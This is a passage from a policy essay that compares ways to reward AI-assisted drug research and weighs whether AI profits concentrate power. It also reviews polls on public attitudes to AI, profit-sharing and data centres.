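| Shorter exclusivity for AI-assisted drugs | Takes half a year off the monopoly, hardly worth the cost of measuring | Takes off seven years, but hiding AI use is worth 14,000 |
| Twelve years from the regulator | Works; rent is 5,300 and litigation falls | Rent is 18,300 unless Congress shortens the period |
| Patent buyouts | Work; recover the deadweight loss | Pay 28,350 for research that cost 6,000 |
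| Prizes and subscriptions | Work if the payments cover the costs | Work, and governments can offer less for later drugs |
| Public trials | Work, because trials are costly anyway | Work, and the same budget tests more drugs |
| Conditions on public money | Work where companies need the help | Weaken, because companies can pay for more of their research |

If AI saves little, the most useful proposals are those that would have been worth trying without it. The larger the savings, the more it matters that the reward can fall as costs do. A fixed exclusivity period could work in either case if Congress reviewed its length every few years against audited costs. Any change would apply only to drugs that had not yet entered human trials, so that companies that had already committed their money would know what they could earn.

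If research costs 6,000, an eight-year period would bring in 16,200 for the example drug. The company's rent would be 10,200, more than the 8,350 it earned before AI, and buyers would gain 18,225 compared with a fourteen-year period. The half-size drug would bring in 8,100, so a company would still develop it.

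## Concentration of power and public support for AI

Most of the proposals above would need a new law, and the companies that stand to lose from them lobby legislators. One common worry is that companies will use the profits from cheaper research to gain power over markets and governments. Another is that the public will turn against AI if it doesn't share in the gains.

### How much money cheaper drug research could bring

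In the 2010 cost model, halving the cost of discovery saves $337 million per approved drug, and a better success rate in phase II raises the saving to $682 million. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so companies would gain $17 billion to $34 billion a year if they kept the whole saving. That is about 1.5% to 3% of annual prescription drug sales, which exceed $1 trillion.

That is a lot of money, but dozens of companies would share it, and they might spend it competing with one another, as they did with the savings from screening robots. A company that sells AI models to every industry could earn far more than medicines alone would bring. The worry about concentrated power therefore applies more to the companies that make the models than to drugmakers.

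### Whether the profits go to a few companies

No drug company has as much as a tenth of world sales, but the market for drugs that treat a single disease is much more concentrated. Two companies sell most weight-loss drugs, and three sell nearly all the insulin in the United States. A patient can't switch to a company that sells drugs for something else, so industry-wide sales shares understate sellers' power over prices.

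Model makers are more concentrated. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns shares in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what businesses spent on building language models into their own software. But none of the three had a secure lead. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share had fallen from about half in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%.

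The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explained in 2025 why the number of companies training leading AI models may shrink. Training is very expensive but serving one more customer costs little, so a company with many customers can spread the training cost more thinly than a small rival can. They also describe current competition as fierce.

Evidence from other industries suggests that AI helps big companies most. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites work by Tania Babina and colleagues, who found that US firms that invested more in AI grew faster and introduced more new products. Larger firms got most of these gains, and their industries became more concentrated. The data end in 2018, before companies could rent a powerful general model by the hour, and AI is now much cheaper for small firms.

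*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyzes a market in which one company owns an AI model, and two rival firms pay to adapt it with their own data and sell competing products. As computing gets cheaper, consumers and the model's owner gain, but the two firms may earn less. Rules that make the firms compete harder on price help consumers only if computing or data preparation is expensive. Otherwise, lower prices leave the firms with too little reason to improve their products. Rules that promote competition on quality always help consumers, but also shift profit from the two firms to the model's owner.

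If drug research followed this pattern, firms that design molecules with rented models would make less profit while the model's owner prospered. But this depends on there being only one model to rent. If several were equally good, the designers could get better terms by making the suppliers compete.

### Buying rivals, data and computing power

A company with high profits can buy a competitor instead of outperforming it. In 2025 Johnson & Johnson paid $14.6 billion for Intra-Cellular, which sells a psychiatric drug, and Pfizer outbid Novo Nordisk for Metsera, an obesity-drug developer, with an offer of up to $10 billion. Such purchases often help patients, because a small company may not be able to pay for late-stage trials. They also reward the people who found the drug.

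Some acquisitions remove a future rival. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma reported in 2021 that acquired drug projects were about a quarter less likely to continue if they overlapped with the buyer's own products. They estimated that 5% to 7% of acquisitions were meant to end the competing project. Competition authorities have trouble spotting these acquisitions because many are too small to be reported.

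Cheaper entry makes buying rivals less attractive. In the running example, a monopolist earns 2,025 a year, and two competitors earn 900 each. If the established company bought its only rival for the equivalent of 900 a year, it would keep 1,125, more than the 900 it would earn by competing. If it also had to buy a second rival for 900, it would keep only 225, less than the 506 it would earn by competing with both. AI that lets many small firms design a similar drug could therefore protect competition even if the established company is rich. The argument is weaker while each new rival still has to raise money for trials.

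Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, begin with Arrow's observation that information is hard to sell because it is cheap to copy. Patents used to give the people who produced information some protection, as did the difficulty of extracting something useful from a mass of published results. AI removes much of that difficulty, so companies with the most computing power and capital can profit from knowledge that others paid to create. Fewer people would then have a reason to produce or share it.

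Vincent and colleagues want producers of information, including scientists, to bargain as a group over how AI companies use their work. In medicine, patients could bargain the same way over their health records. The paper argues for collective bargaining but doesn't test it. It also accepts that AI will make public information easier for everyone to use, which would help a one-person drug company as well as a large one.

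Large technology companies already invest in AI developers that look like their rivals and sell them computing power. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic while selling it computing power. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled staff. These links give the large technology companies a share of the profits even if a younger company has the best model.

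### Turning money into political influence

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups in which each member has little to lose. In the running example, one more year of monopoly brings the seller 2,025 and costs 90 buyers about 34 each. The seller can afford a lobbyist, but no single buyer would pay for one. Insurers and employers partly offset this because they buy for many patients and also lobby.

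Olivier Wouters found that the US drug and health products industry spent $4.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2018, an average of $233 million a year and more than any other industry. Annual spending had reached almost $390 million by 2024. The trade group PhRMA alone spent about $13 million in the first three months of 2025.

The drug industry has often got what it wanted. When Congress added drug coverage to Medicare in 2003, it barred the programme from negotiating prices. The ban lasted until the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which passed over the industry's opposition. In 2025 Congress exempted more drugs for rare diseases from negotiation, which its budget office first estimated would cost about $5 billion over ten years. Companies lobbied for the exemption, but patient groups also supported it, so the lobbying may not have been decisive.

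Extra profit from AI probably wouldn't buy drugmakers much more influence. Lobbying costs them about 0.1% of US drug sales, so they can already afford as much as they think useful. Cheaper research also doesn't make a longer monopoly more valuable, since a drug's yearly profit doesn't depend on what its research cost. Companies would have a new reason to lobby if Congress tried to take the savings back, for instance by shortening exclusivity for drugs found with AI.

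AI companies are newer to politics, and their spending is growing quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million. Much larger sums go to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. One of them, Leading the Future, raised about $125 million in 2025, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It opposes most state regulation of AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law.

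In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. The industry has thus funded both sides of the regulation debate, so AI companies are less likely to act as one bloc on safety rules. They might still unite on taxes or profit-sharing, where their interests are more alike.

AI companies' political spending has had mixed results so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a spending bill, although large technology companies had wanted the ban. That December President Trump signed an order directing the government to challenge state AI laws in court. AI companies don't have to wait for research rents to spend on politics. Investors, who expect large profits later, supplied the money before the companies had earned any rents from drugs or, in most cases, any profit.

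### Open models, small firms and shareholders

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these trail the leading private models by some months. A drugmaker that can do most of a job with a free model won't pay much for a private one, so open models limit what AI companies can charge. Vincent and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the leading models may stay ahead and a company still needs capital to make money from an open model.

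Very small companies can also enter the market, as the one-person company Mithril did before Anthropic bought it. Small firms that expect to make their money by selling themselves to a large company can therefore thrive without weakening the large ones.

Most people would get little of the extra profit through share ownership, even though around six in ten American adults own shares, directly or through a fund, because the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of the value. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, a record according to CBS News, lets ordinary investors buy in, but after early investors and employees had made large gains.

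Even equal ownership would not fully compensate patients. If the 90 buyers in the example owned all the shares in the company, an extra year of monopoly would cost them 3,037.5 as patients and return 2,025 to them as shareholders. The remaining 1,012.5 is deadweight loss. Shared ownership divides the surplus more fairly but does not make the drug available to more people.

The evidence that research rents lead to political power is strongest for the first and last steps. The model market is concentrated, and money does buy access to politicians. The step involving drug research is weak, because neither the savings nor their effect on political spending is large enough to make much difference to drugmakers. The argument is more plausible for AI companies, but it depends on their income from the whole economy, not only from research.

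### What people hope for from AI

Americans' most common hope for AI is that it will cure diseases. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for the first of its Public Record surveys. When respondents picked their top three hopes from a list of 17, 48% included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, and 36% included helping people with disabilities, the second most common choice. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the choice of wording can't easily explain such a large gap.

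Only 15% of the same people trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts. AI companies had the lowest figure of any institution in the survey. Seventy-one percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. So people can hope AI will lead to cures and still distrust the companies that might find them.

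Hoping for a discovery is also different from expecting one. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The samples were 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). The staff know more about the technology, but people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to take a job at an AI company.

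The gap suggests that the prospect of great discoveries builds more support for AI inside the industry than outside it. It doesn't show that the public expects to miss out on the benefits, because the question was about what AI will be able to do.

The Pew Research Center came closer to asking who will benefit in an earlier survey, which questioned about 5,400 adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally more than harm them, compared with 24% of the public. The public was more hopeful about medicine, with 44% expecting a positive effect on medical care.

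### Whether people want a share of the profits

JUST Capital, a non-profit that surveys Americans about how companies behave, found that 65% of respondents thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth that AI companies generate. Support was 75% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans. A cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits was the most popular method in almost every group.

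In June 2026 the research firm Verasight asked about making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Nearly seven in ten respondents supported the plan, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026), and 64% still did when the question mentioned that Senator Bernie Sanders backed it. OpenAI itself has proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans a stake in AI companies, and Bores has proposed an "AI dividend" for workers who lose their jobs, as the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes.

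Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor, asked people to choose between two statements about technology companies. One said that the companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates. The other said that they should be free to profit as much as the market allows. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, 55% chose the first, nearly double the share that chose the second. Some of them may have chosen it because it mentions job losses rather than because it would limit profits.

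In the same poll, people who distrusted the message that AI will create productivity "that benefits everyone" outnumbered those who trusted it by 20 points. This is some of the clearest evidence that Americans doubt they will share in the gains.

None of these polls shows that support for AI depends on sharing. Respondents can approve of a payment from a rich company without giving anything up, and they may dislike AI just as much after receiving it. AI also ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in the Blue Rose poll, although it had risen faster than any other. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy on why AI has not yet divided voters strongly. According to its subtitle, politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people.

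### Experiments that change who gains

An experiment can be more informative than a poll because researchers can change one fact at a time and compare the answers. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, conducted in March 2022 with 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read about a company that introduced a labour-saving technology, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the decision was fair.

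One group read only about job and wage losses. A second read a vague account that also mentioned possible gains. The third saw tables of specific changes in prices, jobs and wages, which the researchers varied at random.

| What people read | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Only losses of jobs and wages | 3.23 |
| Gains and losses, without numbers | 3.68 |
| Gains and losses, with numbers | 3.37 |
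| With numbers, prices unchanged | 3.19 |
| With numbers, prices cut by half | 3.52 |

Price mattered more than any other feature, including the number of jobs lost. It made no difference whether the company made cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines. The vaccine maker is the closest example in these studies to a drug company that uses AI, and people seem to have judged it by the same standard as the others.

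The effect is modest, since halving prices raised the rating by only a third of a point. Support for government policies such as retraining, a basic income or a tax on automation did not change. The experiment shows that people think automation is fairer when buyers gain, but it does not show that they mind when owners gain, because the company's profit was not one of the features.

A later experiment on generative AI, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues' *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, presented 6,000 people in the United States and Canada with different combinations of price and job changes. People were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs in every scenario. They also preferred AI to moving work abroad, especially Democrats.

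These results matter for medicines because cheaper research has little effect on a drug's price while its monopoly lasts. If people judge AI by prices, a drug that AI found at half the usual cost but that sells for the usual $257,000 a year would do little to improve their opinion of AI. This is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by describing the same AI-discovered drug to all participants, varying its price and the company's profit separately, and asking about support for AI in medicine. Patients who would otherwise have had no treatment might well welcome the drug at any price their insurance covered.

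### The drug industry as a precedent

Drug companies are unpopular even though people value their products. In 2019 the pharmaceutical industry ranked last of the 25 industries that Gallup asks Americans to rate, with 58% viewing it negatively and 27% positively. In a poll that year by the health policy group KFF, 59% of Americans said drugs developed over the previous 20 years had made people's lives better, while 79% thought drug prices were unreasonable.

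The pharmaceutical industry's help in ending the pandemic brought it no lasting goodwill. By 2023, only 18% of Americans viewed it positively. That share rose eight points in 2025, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*, but about six in ten adults still viewed the industry negatively. In the same poll, 59% viewed the computer industry positively, although its largest companies are much more profitable than any drugmaker. Computers have been getting better and cheaper for decades, and people see the prices directly. This fits the experiments, in which a lower price made automation seem fairer, and it suggests that high profits alone don't make an industry unpopular.

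Prices can't explain everything. Drug companies also helped cause the opioid epidemic, and some people distrust vaccines. Politics may have contributed to the rise in 2025, because Republicans' average rating of all 25 industries went up nine points after President Trump returned to office.

The comparison between drugmakers and AI companies is closest for an AI company that sells drugs, since it would face the same complaints about prices. It is looser for AI in general, because many people use chatbots for free, while others worry about losing their jobs to a product they have never bought. Patients buy the drugs they need even if they dislike the company, so the industry's poor reputation has not ruined its sales, and the damage has been mainly political. Medicare price negotiation was popular with voters of both parties for years, but Congress did not allow it until 19 years after banning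 it. If AI companies become as unpopular as drugmakers, they could keep their customers for a long time while support for regulation grows.

### Jobs, safety and data centres

People have reasons to oppose AI besides how its profits are divided. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, people marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them and rated how worried they were. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, and 64% of people were at least somewhat worried about it. The next most common fears were people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Fear of job loss is partly about who gains, since a worker who shared in the savings would have less to lose. But a share of the savings would not replace a career or reduce misinformation.

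Safety is a separate concern, and cheaper medicines will not win over someone who thinks an AI model is dangerous. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% of respondents included legal liability for harm among their top three choices and 44% included putting safety before growth.

Data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, have produced the strongest local opposition. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about them in ten states, by CNBC's count, and voters sided against data centres in nearly every one (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news organisation Capital B. Votes are better evidence than polls of how strongly people feel, but measures reach the ballot where residents have already organised, so the places that voted were probably more hostile than average.

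National polls are less one-sided. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reported that 40% of 1,000 Americans supported data centres in their area in November 2025 and 32% opposed them. *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026), from the environmental campaign group Climate Power, found that voters favoured building data centres in the United States by 43% to 34% but opposed them in their own community by 44% to 35%. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) put support for a local data centre at about 20% in June 2026, down from a little under half in polls six months earlier, though some of that drop may come from comparing different surveys.

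People object mostly to what happens near their homes. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, 58.8% said they would think about higher energy or water prices if someone proposed a data centre nearby, and 50.4% about pollution and other environmental damage. Only 27.1% mentioned jobs and 26.7% tax revenue. The poll that Axios reported found that worries about quality of life explained twice as much of people's support as electricity prices did. According to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), people ask whether the building would make their community a better or worse place to live.

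The dispute over data centres is also about who gains, but it differs from the dispute over drug profits. Residents bear the noise and higher bills, while most of the benefit goes to customers and shareholders elsewhere. A cheaper cancer drug would not settle the dispute, because few people would connect the drug with a nearby data centre. Lower electricity bills or a share of the tax revenue might help, though lost quality of life is harder to compensate for. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 8,512 adults, more people thought data centres' economic effects were mostly positive than mostly negative, so many opponents may already accept that a data centre would bring their town money.

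Americans are forming their opinions about data centres and jobs now, while most drugs found with current AI tools are years from approval. Americans will therefore judge AI mainly by its effects on work, bills and neighbourhoods for several more years, whatever the medicines eventually cost.
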